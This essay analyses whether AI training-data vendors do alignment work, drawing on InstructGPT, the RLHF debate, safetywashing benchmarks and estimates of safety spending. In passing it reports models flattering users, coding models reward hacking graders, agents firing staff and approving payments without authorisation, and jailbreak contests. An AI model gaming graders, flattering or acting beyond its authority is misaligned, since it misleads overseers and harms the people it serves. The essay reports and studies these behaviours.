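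Scale AI makes a more modest claim. Jason Droege, then its chief executive, wrote in a company letter that Scale was building towards a future in which AI is "aligned with human values". In *Scale's role in building a safer internet*, the company says it provides "high-quality evaluation and alignment data". But it calls its contributors' work on harmful prompts a "relatively small but important part" of what they do for model safety and performance.

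People outside the vendors have also used the "alignment" label. *Alignment-as-a-service* (2024), an article in Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, applied it to Scale and its newer rivals. The label fit better then, when the new business was mostly data for RLHF.

### The argument step by step

Chen has not set out his case as a formal argument, but it amounts to this:

1. A model learns what to aim at from the signal its developer trains it on.
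2. For many goals, that signal has to come from people.
3. Careful judgement gives a better signal than quick or careless judgement.
4. So the people who produce careful judgement do part of the work of aligning the model.

There is good evidence that the training signal shapes how a model behaves. InstructGPT sometimes hedged when a simple question had a clear answer, and Ouyang and colleagues suspected this was partly because they had told annotators to reward humility. Chen says some models put a metaphor in every sentence of their creative writing, and he thinks this is because their developers used a score that rewarded literary imagery. Chalkidis (2025), a computer scientist at the University of Copenhagen, argues that what alignment covers in practice depends mainly on the values a developer selects and the data it uses to instil them.

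It is harder to show that the signal determines a model's aims. Testing honesty means comparing what a model says with what it believes. Ouyang and colleagues wanted InstructGPT to be honest but could not observe its beliefs, so they measured whether its statements were true. Annotators can't observe a model's beliefs either, so a model that earns high marks for answers that look honest may have learned to be honest, or only to avoid the falsehoods that annotators catch. More careful annotators catch more falsehoods, which makes these two outcomes more similar but not identical.

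Chen uses the example of an eight-line poem about the moon to support the claim that the signal must come from people. A simple program can count the lines and look for the word "moon", but it can't tell whether the poem surprises or moves a reader. A Surge speaker at the AI Engineer conference said of using AI to build training tasks that "you can't push the frontier forward from within the frontier."

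Chen also told Lenny's Podcast that developers will need people until they reach AGI, almost by definition, because until then models still have something to learn. That doesn't follow, since a model can also learn from a proof checker or a set of software tests. It also doesn't fit easily with what he told Every in June 2026, that it seems AI will soon be capable of everything humans can do, which would presumably include judging poems.

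A better reason to think that people are necessary is that even a very capable judge needs evidence from them to learn what users want. But developers may not need much of this evidence, and they could get some of it from their own users without paying annotators.

The claim that careful judgement gives a better signal is plausible but hard to test without already knowing which judgements are good. Agreement between annotators is a common check, but Chen rejects it for complex work such as poetry and mathematics, according to Weights & Biases, which hosted him on its podcast. Surge relies partly on training models on its annotators' work and checking whether the models improve. This requires a trustworthy measure of improvement, which developers do not always have. In another podcast interview, *CEO of Surge AI Edwin Chen on Why Frontier Labs Are Diverging*, Chen described a leading developer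 whose models got worse for six to twelve months without anyone knowing.

### InstructGPT, the founding evidence

The best evidence for the vendors' case is InstructGPT, a 2022 project run by OpenAI's alignment team. About 40 contractors from Upwork and Scale wrote and ranked answers to tens of thousands of prompts. Raters preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to answers from GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When both had 175 billion, raters preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time. Giving GPT-3 a prompt with examples of how to follow instructions reduced this to 71%, so part of the advantage was available without further training.

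For the largest model, the supervised training and reinforcement learning behind this improvement took less than 2% of the computing that OpenAI had used to train GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, for their customers' tasks, spending more on alignment was a better investment than training a larger model.

OpenAI also compared the contractors' work with a much larger supply of ready-made data. It trained two versions of GPT-3, each on about a million examples from a different public collection of language tasks. Raters preferred a model trained only on the contractors' demonstrations to either version at least 70% of the time. The contractors' care may not fully explain this result, because their demonstrations may also have been more relevant to the test prompts. Those prompts came from OpenAI's customers, who mainly wanted open-ended writing and brainstorming, while the public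 collections concentrated on tasks that are easy to score automatically.

The raters in these comparisons were contractors too, so the results might show only that the model had been fitted to one group's preferences. Ouyang and colleagues checked this with annotators who had supplied no training data. These annotators preferred InstructGPT about as often, though they came from the same vendors. On tasks where the answer should use only the text provided, InstructGPT also made things up less, 21% of the time against 41% for GPT-3. On the TruthfulQA benchmark, it gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3.

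The 1.3-billion-parameter model was an exception. It did slightly worse on TruthfulQA than a GPT-3 model of the same size, even though raters preferred it to a model more than a hundred times larger. A developer that looked only at ratings would have missed this.

InstructGPT was also better at doing what users asked than at staying within limits. When asked to be respectful, it produced about 25% fewer toxic answers than GPT-3, but when asked to be toxic, it was much more toxic than GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues thought its greatest limitation might be that it usually followed instructions even when this could cause harm.

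These results show how much human judgement added to a model that had only learned to continue text. Developers now know how to turn such a model into an assistant, and they cannot use the results to estimate how much another batch of ratings would add.

### Is contributing to alignment enough?

Vendors can argue that their ratings affect which aims a model learns, whereas electricity, which alignment also requires, does not. That would explain why their work counts as alignment when nobody would call a power company an alignment organisation. With the same chips and algorithm, a model will be more flattering if annotators reward flattery than if they mark it down. Ouyang and colleagues accept that their contractors' beliefs and backgrounds may have affected InstructGPT's behaviour. To save money, they collected only one contractor's label for most comparisons, so one person's view often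 determined which output was recorded as better.

But annotators mostly apply standards that someone else has set. OpenAI's researchers wrote the instructions that InstructGPT's annotators followed. Ouyang and colleagues also point out that a business using the model may want to keep people on its platform for as long as possible, which those people may not want.

If a developer with that goal ordered ratings of which answers would keep users chatting, careful annotators would give it a better signal than careless ones, and the resulting model would be worse for its users. Careful judgement brings a model closer to whatever the developer asked for, which is alignment only if the developer asked for the right thing. Chen seems to accept this, since he told Every that the choice comes down to the people in charge of the products. He also says Surge can take a long-term view because it has no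 venture investors to satisfy. His case would be much stronger with an example of Surge refusing an order for engagement data, or persuading a developer to drop one.

Ouyang and colleagues suggest a stricter standard in a footnote. They distinguish work meant to advance the alignment of general-purpose models from the common company practice of training models on human data to perform well for a specific use. By that standard, Scale's contractors were doing alignment work on InstructGPT because OpenAI's alignment team was running the project, but ranking answers for an insurer's chatbot would not have counted. This test is sensible for alignment research but too strict for alignment itself, because an insurer's chatbot that stops inventing policy terms is better aligned with its users, whatever the insurer's motive.

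### Ratings of honesty and rubrics for finance

The argument fits ratings of honesty well. One model on Surge's leaderboard answered a question about dopamine with citations after every claim. Experts in pharmacology and neuroscience followed the links and found real papers that had nothing to do with the claims. Training on verdicts like theirs would penalise a model for false support, which a quick vote would probably have rewarded.

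Many finance tasks fit this argument less well. Chen describes an environment in which a model fills in a spreadsheet and earns its reward if cell B22 contains the correct profit or loss. An expert has to design the task and work out the answer, but a program can then do the grading, and the correct figure doesn't depend on anyone's values. A model that can't do the accounting has a capability problem. Much of the teaching Chen describes also seems to cover ordinary subjects. When Every's interviewer asked him for an example of how it had changed in a year, he chose mathematics.

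Chen's best reply is that how a model reaches an answer also matters. A model may fail 50 times and then land on the right number by luck, or it may trick the grader. If the grader checks only cell B22, these attempts get the same score as honest work. Someone has to judge what conduct is acceptable in reaching the answer.

Surge's HANDBOOK.md benchmark tests whether agents doing office work can follow company handbooks of up to 124 pages. No leading model scored above 25% when Surge released it in June 2026. In the tests, agents fired employees without authorisation and approved self-submitted expenses. Some of these may be capability failures, in which the agent overlooked a rule rather than chose to break it. But training that penalises unauthorised payments teaches a model to stay within limits, even though the subject is finance.

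Vendors can therefore drop the claim that all their work is alignment and argue instead that human judgement helps to align a model when it teaches the model which of its possible behaviours people want. The annotator need not discover anything new, just as a nurse who gives vaccinations practises medicine without doing medical research. On this view, an accountant writing a rubric for expense claims does alignment work when adding a criterion that the right person must approve each claim. A criterion that the total must be correct would usually be about capability.

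## The case that vendors supply only inputs, and mostly for capability

A critic can agree that an accountant's criterion about approvals makes a model better behaved and still deny that the company paying the accountant does alignment work. The critic might argue that vendors only supply materials while developers do the aligning, or that most of the money buys capability. Either could be true without the other. The crowdworkers who attacked Anthropic's chat model in 2022 supplied only raw material, but all of it went towards making models less harmful. Mechanize, a startup that sells RL environments, designs its own tasks and graders, but their purpose is to teach models to do jobs.

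### Developers give the orders

According to the materials argument, aligning a model means deciding how it should behave, training it to behave that way and checking whether the training worked. Developers do all three. For *WebGPT* (2021), which trained a model to answer questions by browsing the web, OpenAI got about three-quarters of its human data from 46 Surge contractors. OpenAI gave contractors a video and a detailed instruction document, put candidates through a paid trial and checked their work by hand. Its researchers also did about 100 of the comparisons themselves and tracked how often the contractors agreed with them, so the researchers' judgement was the standard the contractors had to meet.

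OpenAI chose InstructGPT's contractors in a similar way. Chalkidis notes in *Decoding Alignment* (2025) that the screening mainly measured how closely candidates agreed with the developers about which content was sensitive and which answers were better. OpenAI has published nothing comparable about GPT-4 or its successors, so the best evidence on who makes these decisions is several years old.

In a more recent case, a leaked Meta document of more than 200 pages defined which chatbot behaviours the company's staff and contractors should accept, according to a Reuters report quoted by Willison (2025), a programmer who blogs about AI. The rules let chatbots have "sensual" chats with children and offer false medical information. A contractor who applied them carefully would have approved answers that most people would find appalling, and Meta would have been at fault.

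Vendors also learn little about what happens after delivery, as one founder admitted to Barber and Denain. They can therefore check whether their data is accurate, but not whether it improved a model's aims. Some developers have started building more environments themselves, partly to keep their training priorities confidential. Another founder thought the big vendors' main offering was that "they have the guys", meaning they can staff a project faster than a developer could hire.

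A data vendor is in much the same position as a firm that conducts interviews for a social scientist. The scientist decides what to study, writes the questions, chooses whom to ask and analyses the answers. The firm finds and trains interviewers and rejects careless work. Bad interviewing could ruin the study, but the firm would not normally claim the findings as its own.

The comparison is convincing for alignment research, where the product is knowledge, but less so for alignment itself. Interviewers try to keep their own opinions out of the results, while annotators are paid for their opinions, which shape how the model behaves.

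### Design decisions in data work

Defenders of the vendors can reply that the materials argument underrates data work, as the AI field has long done. In *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work*, a 2021 study for Google, Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues interviewed 53 AI practitioners in India, the United States and East and West Africa, working in fields such as health, farming and road safety. All but about four had experienced what the study calls a data cascade, in which a problem with the data causes a chain of later failures. Some went unnoticed for two or three years. Practitioners said that work on models brought publications and jobs, while improvements to data were hard to track and seldom rewarded.

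One team in India built a model to predict where poachers would strike. Once it was in use, patrollers disputed the locations it predicted, and the team learned that most of the poaching attacks were missing from its data. Following the model could have left other areas unguarded. The patrollers' knowledge could have prevented this mistake, but the team drew on it only afterwards. Sambasivan and colleagues found that teams mostly used such experts to collect data or fix problems, and rarely involved them throughout a project.

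The study shows that choices about data can decide whether a system works. It is weaker evidence about vendors, because about three-quarters of the practitioners had gathered data from scratch through field partners, and few worked on language. The study also found that developers kept experts away from the important decisions, which is close to the materials argument's claim about annotators. Scale AI (2021), which sold good data and so had a strong reason to promote the study, nevertheless welcomed it within months as the first the company had seen that tried to quantify the effects of bad data.

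An early OpenAI project is more direct evidence that vendors make design decisions. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) describes how Scale changed its usual quality checks because the tasks were subjective. Scale taught the task to a few trusted annotators, then used examples on which several of them agreed as benchmarks. OpenAI's researchers supplied only a small number of reference labels. An annotator who kept disagreeing with the trusted few would have looked unreliable, so Scale's choice of those few probably influenced which preferences the model learned. That choice could matter a lot because pairs of annotators agreed only 38% of the time on one task and 46% on another.

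Vendors also give their contractors instructions about how chatbots should behave. The magazine Inc. uncovered safety guidelines for Surge's contractors, according to the technology site Futurism. Surge last updated the guidelines in July 2024, and they cover medical advice, hate speech, violence and sexually explicit content. Surge may have written these rules itself or adapted a customer's, but in either case its contractors had to make difficult decisions about how chatbots should respond.

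Companies that build environments decide even more, because they usually design the grader, and a grader with a loophole rewards cheating. A researcher told Barber and Denain that a coding model might search for a published solution or look at later versions of the code that already contain the fix. One founder said it takes "many many iterations" to check for such tricks. A vendor can prevent the model from learning a trick by closing the loophole, but only if someone thinks of the trick first.

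The argument that vendors supply only inputs is strong for ratings that annotators produce under a developer's detailed instructions, and much weaker for environments. But environments are the product that looks most intended to improve capability.

### Mercor's and Mechanize's stated aims

Mechanize is open about wanting to increase capability. In *Announcing Mechanize Inc*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) promised data and environments for "the full automation of the economy", which they wanted to achieve as soon as possible. They called the market "absurdly large", since American workers earn about $18 trillion a year and workers worldwide about $60 trillion. They planned to fix models' unreliability, their trouble with long contexts and their inability to carry out long plans without going off course. These are mostly capability problems. Mechanize currently concentrates on software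 engineering and leaves model training to its customers.

The same three founders agree that designing tasks is skilled work. In *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025) predict that developers will turn away from tasks made cheaply by large numbers of low-paid contractors, because poor tasks waste expensive computing and produce a weaker model. They expect full-time specialists to spend months developing the context for tasks and crafting each one individually. The vendors' defenders are therefore right that the work takes skill, but at Mechanize that skill goes into making models more capable.

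In *Organizing human intelligence to power the AI economy*, Mercor's founders call human expertise the bottleneck in AI and say they will find the best experts in every profession to train models. The company's APEX benchmarks measure whether models can do economically valuable work. Fortune (2025) describes a version with 200 tasks taken from the work of investment bankers, lawyers, consultants and physicians.

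In November 2026, Mercor's chief executive, Foody, wrote that "Labs want models that do economically valuable work". He noted that the United States alone has more than 800 occupations, each with workflows that nobody has yet evaluated models on. Neither this announcement nor the founders' mission statement mentions alignment or safety. In *The Secret Mercor Master Plan*, Foody (2025) described training AI models as only the first step in a plan to solve "global labor allocation", or matching people with the work that suits them best.

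One of Mercor's statements sounds like Chen's argument. In *Unlocking human potential in the AI economy*, Foody (2025) lists understanding intent and "deciding what should be done, not just what can be done" among the things AI struggles with. A model that learns these skills from Mercor's experts would be better aligned with its users. But Foody wants models to learn them because they "drive economically valuable work", and one of his examples is a banker training an agent to do financial analysis more efficiently.

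Companies write mission statements for investors, customers and recruits, so Mercor's talk of the economy deserves the same caution as Surge's talk of alignment. The two companies sell similar products, and a rubric has the same effect on a model whatever the vendor calls it. Still, if customers mainly wanted safety, it would be odd for vendors to leave it out when describing themselves. A founder told Barber and Denain that developers focus very heavily on what is valuable and can be quantified.

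Work done for commercial reasons can also be alignment work, because customers pay for good behaviour too. A bank, for example, has little use for an agent that makes unauthorised payments. The products with the best claim to be alignment work may therefore also have been the ones that made AI profitable, as some critics say of RLHF.

### The dispute over RLHF

Paul Christiano worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 until early 2021 because he hoped it would help with alignment. Christiano (2023) defended that decision in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, two months after ChatGPT came out. He argued that it is hard to make progress on difficult alignment problems before anyone has implemented a basic solution. Like RLHF, some more ambitious methods, such as having models debate each other to help a human judge, depend on learning from expensive human judgement. RLHF also makes it easier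 to create realistic examples of failures, such as a model that misleads the people rating it.

The main objection was that RLHF makes AI more useful and profitable, and so speeds up the development of dangerous capabilities. Christiano replied that training a model to imitate good answers works nearly as well, so RLHF mattered little to revenue at that point. He also argued that other people would have developed RLHF anyway as it became more valuable.

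Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, the forum where the post appeared, found this hard to believe so soon after ChatGPT's release. In the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, he argued that RLHF was the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. He thought ChatGPT had done as much for capabilities research as $10 billion of investment, mostly because of RLHF. Christiano thought ChatGPT succeeded mainly because it was an easy-to-use conversational assistant and because people had not noticed how much language models had improved since GPT-3.

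Their disagreement narrowed once they compared numbers. Habryka put total investment in AI in 2023 at $200–500 billion, on a very broad definition, which made $10 billion an increase of 2–5%. Christiano said he could probably accept that. He guessed that without the release of ChatGPT, artificial general intelligence would arrive one to four weeks later. Habryka guessed 8 to 16 weeks, partly because he thought the extra money would go more directly into building such systems.

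The commenters also looked for a direct test of what RLHF had added. OpenAI had released two similar models, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003. It trained the first to imitate the outputs that human reviewers had rated highest, and the second with a reward model and reinforcement learning. Christiano had seen comparisons that suggested the second was only modestly better. OpenAI may also have changed the underlying model or the data, so the difference may not be due to reinforcement learning alone.

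Habryka's counterexample was Sydney, Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which behaved so badly in early 2023 that he called it "economically unviable". He relied on another commenter's guess that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF. If the guess was right, Sydney may have needed RLHF to be a viable product. But Microsoft may simply have trained Sydney badly, as a reply in the thread suggested.

Christiano's defence of RLHF is weaker when applied to vendors. He compared RLHF with imitating good answers, but those also cost money because people had to write or select them. OpenAI used human ratings for both davinci models. Paid human judgement may therefore have added a lot to ChatGPT's commercial success, even if RLHF itself added little.

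That would not show that the ratings made models more capable. Christiano thought RLHF made models more useful without seeming to add abilities directly relevant to risk. Habryka objected that better behaviour attracted money and competitors, which is a drawback of alignment work rather than a reason to call it something else.

Another commenter argued that Christiano's work on RLHF either made no difference, because others would have developed it anyway, or did harm by advancing capabilities. Christiano replied that doing something sooner or differently matters, and that any harm has to be weighed against the benefits. This reply applies less to vendors. If a developer can place the same order with a competitor next week, a vendor makes little difference, good or bad, unless its data is better.

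Christiano also rejected any "vague association" between progress on RLHF and progress on alignment. He thought research should address an important failure, such as models not giving correct answers where people cannot easily judge them, or knowing what people want but doing something else. Most orders for ratings would not meet this standard because they involve questions that annotators can already judge. Surge's pharmacologists came closer to meeting it when they traced convincing citations to irrelevant papers.

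### Safety scores that rise with capability

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) tested the more general suspicion that many apparent improvements in safety are just improvements in capability. It uses the term "safetywashing" for presenting capability improvements as safety improvements.

They began with the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability tests, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They put the scores on a common scale and used principal component analysis to find the weighted sum that best captures the differences between the models:

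capabilities score of a model = w₁ × score on test 1 + w₂ × score on test 2 + … + w₁₂ × score on test 12

This number accounted for about 71% of the variation in the models' results. Ren and colleagues then ranked the models by capabilities score and by each safety benchmark, and measured how similar the rankings were. A correlation of 100% means the order is identical, and 0% means no relation. A negative figure means more capable models tend to do worse on safety.

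| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | recognises everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | another model, standing in for people, rates its answers highly | 78.7% |
| Chatbot Arena | users vote for its answers | 62.1% |
| Human jailbreaks | resists prompts written to get round its safeguards | −31.4% |
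| Sycophancy | does not repeat back the answer a user prefers | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. A single test usually correlates more strongly with a combined score than with another single test. The capabilities score captured about 71% of the variation, so a typical capability test should correlate with it at roughly 84%, the square root of 0.71. MT-Bench, which many researchers treated as a measure of alignment, came close to that level. Chatbot Arena, now called LMArena, had a lower but still strong correlation with capability. Ren and colleagues concluded that about half of the safety benchmarks they examined mostly track capability.

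This result weakens the case for calling preference data alignment work. MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena measure or estimate how much people like a model's answers, and preference data trains a model to give answers people like. People also prefer competent answers, so a vendor whose data raises a model's score on either benchmark may have produced a gain that a developer could also get by training a larger model.

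The figures are approximate and describe models from 2024 or earlier. With only 26 models, the true correlation for Chatbot Arena could plausibly be anywhere from about 30% to 80%. A correlation across models also does not show how a particular dataset affects one model. For example, InstructGPT's advantage over a GPT-3 model of the same size cannot have come from size. Ren and colleagues accept that comparing versions of the same model is one way to control for capability, but argue that researchers and companies soon abandon such norms.

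Ren and colleagues also expect more from safety work than a reasonable definition of alignment requires. They want it to achieve something that ordinary progress would not, but a model that understands instructions better is in one sense better aligned, even if every larger model understands them too. They list several ways in which work can get the safety label without meeting their standard, and one is by coming from a safety team. This counts against the test in Ouyang and colleagues' footnote, under which ranking answers for InstructGPT qualified as alignment work because of the project's purpose.

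The vendors' case is strongest on problems that greater capability does not solve. The negative correlation for sycophancy means that the more capable models in the study were more likely to tell users what they wanted to hear. Larger models alone would not have fixed this, so ratings that penalise flattery could make a difference. Chen complains about flattery more than almost anything else, and the study supports him on this point.

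Ren and colleagues advise developers not to claim safety improvements unless safety has improved by more than capability alone would explain. Vendors could apply the same rule to their data. A vendor could train two copies of a model, one with its data and one without, and compare how often each flatters users, gives in to attacks or takes unauthorised actions. A higher preference score alone would not be enough, because it would show only that raters liked the answers more. The vendor would also have to report both copies' scores on general capability tests. If the copy trained on the data behaved better but was no more capable, the vendor could fairly sell the data as alignment. If that copy was also more capable, the vendor would have to show that this did not explain the better behaviour.

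### The facts in dispute

No evidence will settle the disagreement over whether alignment includes all kinds of helpfulness, but the two sides also expect to find different facts.

If the vendors are right, a substantial share of what developers buy should concern honesty, restraint and safe conduct. Critics expect most of it to be code, spreadsheets and other professional work. The vendors' defenders expect careful human judgement to improve models' behaviour in ways that greater capability would not, while critics doubt that it does much more than make models please raters. The two sides also disagree about whether developers could replace most annotators with AI feedback without making their models behave worse.

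The materials argument also depends on facts about the vendors. If they do more than fill orders, some of them should be discovering things about alignment that others can use. They should also be able to turn down a bad order, even from one of their few large customers.

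## How much of what developers buy concerns safe behaviour

Developers probably spend closer to 5% than to 20% of their data budgets on safe behaviour, narrowly defined as honesty, restraint and the refusal of harmful requests. This is a rough estimate, because no developer publishes the figure and all the evidence is indirect. Research papers from 2022 and 2023 give exact counts, but their datasets are out of date. People in the industry describe recent orders but seldom give amounts. Companies that sell safety testing announce their revenue, but they want it to look large.

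### Counts from 2022 and 2023

Anthropic kept safety data separate from other data when it trained an early chat assistant. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) describe two tasks for crowdworkers. They either asked the model for help and chose the more helpful of two replies, or tried to provoke it and chose the more harmful one. Anthropic collected these comparisons in three rounds:

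| Model the crowdworkers talked to | Helpfulness comparisons | Harmlessness comparisons | Harmlessness share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early model | 44,000 | 42,000 | 49% |
| Early model, showing only its best drafts | 52,000 | 2,000 | 4% |
| Models retrained roughly every week | 22,000 | 0 | 0% |
| All rounds | 118,000 | 44,000 | 27% |

Harmlessness made up 27% of the work overall, but its share fell from half to none over the rounds. Part of the reason may be that crowdworkers on the harmlessness task steered each conversation towards the worse reply. Bai and colleagues came to believe that this made it harder to train a model that was both helpful and harmless.

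The helpfulness column also contains some data about honesty, so the harmlessness share leaves out some of the good behaviour that Anthropic was trying to buy. Anthropic told the crowdworkers that "lying isn't helpful" and asked them to reward only answers that were both honest and helpful. It did not expect them to check many facts, though, and they often preferred replies with broken web links.

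Meta's data is better evidence about vendors than Anthropic's, because Meta bought its data from vendors, while Anthropic recruited its own crowdworkers. *Llama 2* (2023) reports that Meta collected 1,418,091 comparisons for helpfulness and safety. For one experiment, Meta combined all of its safety data, about 100,000 samples, with about 900,000 helpfulness samples, so safety made up about a tenth of the data in that experiment. If the rest of the 1.4 million comparisons were all about helpfulness, safety made up about 7% of what Meta collected.

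Only 18% of the safety comparisons paired a safe reply with an unsafe one, or about 18,000 comparisons if that proportion held across the whole set. Both replies were safe in 47% and both were unsafe in 35%. The model could still learn from these which of two safe replies was more useful, or which of two unsafe ones was less bad.

"Safety" also had a limited meaning in this project. Meta's instructions covered crime, hateful or harmful content, and unqualified medical, legal or financial advice, which are mostly things a user might ask a chatbot to say. An agent that deletes a customer's files without permission is a different problem, and a count of refusals from 2023 does not show how much developers now spend on preventing it.

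Safety data can be a small share of what a developer buys even if the developer cares about safety. Meta stopped ordering written examples of safe answers after a few thousand, because its model had learned quickly and often wrote more detailed answers than the average annotator. Meta also trained its safety reward model partly on harmlessness comparisons that Anthropic had released for free.

Anthropic trained the main models in *Constitutional AI* (December 2022) using human feedback on helpfulness only, and had a model judge harmlessness. If other developers did the same, they would have bought less safety data while training on just as much.

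Later disclosures are less useful. *TuCo* (2025), a study of how fine-tuning affects a model's individual answers, summarises what several developers have revealed about their open models. Llama 3 and Gemma had safety data in their post-training, while Mistral's model was trained only to follow instructions, apparently without safety data. The summary gives no quantities, so it doesn't show how much safety data any developer bought.

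### Why the share of spending is probably lower

Counting comparisons probably overstates the share of money spent on safety today, because the newer products cost far more per item. Suppose a comparison takes ten minutes and the vendor charges $45 an hour. Each comparison then costs the developer $7.50, and a safety set as large as Meta's costs $750,000. The same money would buy 750 tasks for RL environments at $1,000 each. A developer that spent $100 million on such tasks and also bought the whole safety set would spend less than 1% of the total on safety.

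A writer who trains models on expert reasoning describes the same difference in price in Reboot's *Training large language models on my loved ones' data*. Experts can earn $50 an hour, the writer says, because developers will pay over 100 times as much to gain a few points on reasoning benchmarks. The multiple may be exaggerated, but difficult reasoning problems plausibly make up a larger share of what developers spend than of the items they buy.

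Safety data can be expensive too. Checking whether an agent respects a company's approval rules requires a simulated office, and checking pharmacology citations requires a pharmacologist. If most of the safety data developers now buy is of these kinds, safety data's share of spending may have fallen less than the calculation suggests.

### What developers order now

The best recent evidence on demand comes from vendors, who say in *Feeding the machine* that developers most want data from fields where the work is valuable and the answers are easy to check. Software engineering is the largest field, followed by finance and consulting. Law is popular, but legal work has proved harder to grade automatically. Physics, chemistry and mathematics are also in demand, and one vendor had received a request for woodworking data.

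Barber and Denain heard much the same from their 18 interviewees. The market for environments began with mathematics and coding. One interviewee thought demand for mathematics might now be shrinking, and a founder said mathematical skill doesn't carry over well to other work. Coding environments have become more realistic, and a model may have to use a code repository, a project tracker and an editor, as an engineer would. Demand is growing fast for office tasks such as expense reports, slides and updates to customer records.

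Neither account lists safety among the fields in high demand. Buyers also seem to want few environments for testing. An employee of one environment company told Barber and Denain that requests for training environments outnumbered requests for benchmarks by 10 or 20 to one. At that ratio, tests of every kind, including tests of skill, would make up only 5–9% of that company's requests.

But this evidence could easily miss safety work. Barber and Denain, who were studying environments, note that people in the business treat RLHF as a separate category, often handled by different companies. Someone who builds copies of Salesforce might never hear of a large order for honesty ratings. Developers also still buy ratings. Surge's chief executive, Edwin Chen, told *Feeding the machine* that demand for the older kinds of data was still rising.

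A list of fields also doesn't show what the data is for. A developer could hire lawyers to teach a model how to draft contracts or when to tell a user to see a lawyer, and a vendor would probably record both jobs as law. Many vendors don't know what happens to their work after delivery, so even an honest vendor might not be able to split its sales by purpose.

Developers also pay for some good behaviour when they buy ordinary tasks. Barber and Denain's interviewees most often said they wanted environments that resist reward hacking. If a model cannot fool the grader of a coding task, the task teaches it to program without rewarding it for cheating. The developer may care only about the programming, and would then have no reason to record part of the price as safety spending.

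These accounts are good evidence that most of the market's growth comes from coding and office work, but much weaker evidence that safety spending is tiny, because neither set of interviews was designed to measure it.

### Red-team labour as a product

Red-teaming is the easiest safety purchase to identify, because its only purpose is to find bad behaviour. Developers can get it from general vendors such as Surge and Scale, from firms that specialise in testing, or from public contests. Scale has said that harmful prompts are a relatively small part of its contributors' work on model safety and performance. No other large vendor has come closer to stating how much of its work concerns safety, but Scale gave no number and its remark covers only one kind of safety work.

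Alice, an Israeli company formerly called ActiveFence, is one of the larger specialists. Its researchers try to make a model misbehave before it is released (Dina, 2026). The company names Anthropic, Google and Cohere as customers but will not say which models it has tested. Alice (2026) says it works with eight of the top ten AI developers and has nearly $100 million in annual recurring revenue.

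Only part of that revenue comes from testing models for developers. According to SiliconANGLE's *Alice raises $140M as its AI security business grows more than 500%* (2026), Alice began in 2018 by tracking fraud rings and extremist networks for consumer platforms. It now also sells testing and protective software to large enterprises. Its sales to AI developers must therefore be below $100 million, possibly far below.

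Irregular, another Israeli firm, tests what models can do in cyberattacks and how well they resist attacks. It lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and government agencies among those that have relied on its work. It claimed "millions of dollars" in annual revenue when it announced an $80 million investment, according to SecurityWeek's *Irregular Raises $80 Million for AI Security Testing Lab*. Some of its work measures dangerous capabilities rather than alignment. Knowing that a model is able to help a hacker is useful for safety, but it doesn't show whether the model would actually do so.

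Gray Swan, based in Pittsburgh, runs contests in which people win prizes for getting models to break their rules. Kahn (2026) reports in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* that Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI sponsored $300,000 in prizes for Gray Swan's largest contest, in October 2026. The company also runs private contests for developers, in which participants go through vetting, sign non-disclosure agreements and sometimes attack models that have no safeguards.

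About 15,000 people belong to Gray Swan's online community. If they had all entered the October contest, the average prize would have been $20, so for most of them testing is a hobby or a way to learn. The best performer on the original platform was a lawyer from Melbourne. Testing agents takes more technical skill than testing chatbots did, and Gray Swan's chief executive told Kahn that fewer people are now able and willing to do it. The company offers beginners' challenges and certificates, and invites top performers to join paid testing projects.

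Other red-teamers earn wages or piece rates. Anthropic's early crowdworkers came from Mechanical Turk, which pays by the task, and from Upwork, where Anthropic could pay by the hour. Bai and colleagues found that hourly pay made it easier to encourage careful conversations, but the Mechanical Turk workers were much faster and produced about 80% of the data. Anthropic warned them that they might see upsetting material and often invited them to switch to the helpfulness task.

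Participants in Gray Swan's contests have produced more than a million records of attacks, which the company also uses to train its monitoring software and an automated red-teamer, according to RegTech Analyst's *Gray Swan raises $40m to make AI deployment secure*. The prize money is therefore a poor measure of what their work is worth to the company or its customers.

Developers reveal some of these purchases in system cards, the documents they publish about the testing of a new model. Sequoia Capital's *Partnering with Irregular* mentions that OpenAI cited Irregular's evaluations in its cards for o3, o4-mini and GPT-5, among others. Sequoia has invested in Irregular and is advertising it, but anyone can check the cards. They can show who tested a model and what the tester found, but they do not include the fee or the share of the developer's training data that concerns safety.

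Demand for outside testing is growing. Anthropic and OpenAI are expanding their work with outside evaluators, despite doubts about the state of the science and the evaluators' independence (Huo, 2026, *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*). Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have also promised the White House that they will hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026 (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). If each of the six spent $20 million a year on auditors, the total would be $120 million, more than all of Alice's revenue, but companies that sell training data might receive little of it.

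### What different shares would be worth

Industry insiders' rough estimate of $10 billion for the whole market in 2025 is probably too high for payments to vendors alone, which may have been nearer $4 billion. By late 2026, $10 billion is easier to believe. The table applies three possible safety shares to both sums:

| Share spent on safe behaviour | If the market is $10 billion | If the market is $4 billion |
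|---|---|---|
| 5% | $500 million | $200 million |
| 20% | $2 billion | $800 million |
| 50% | $5 billion | $2 billion |

Even the smallest of these sums, $200 million, is at least twice Alice's revenue from all its customers. If the market is $10 billion, vendors would match Alice if 1% of their sales concerned safe behaviour. If it is $4 billion, they would need 2.5%. Alice is only one of the specialist testers, most of which do not publish their sales. If all of them together sold $300 million of testing a year, vendors would need 3% of the $10 billion market or 7.5% of the $4 billion market to match them.

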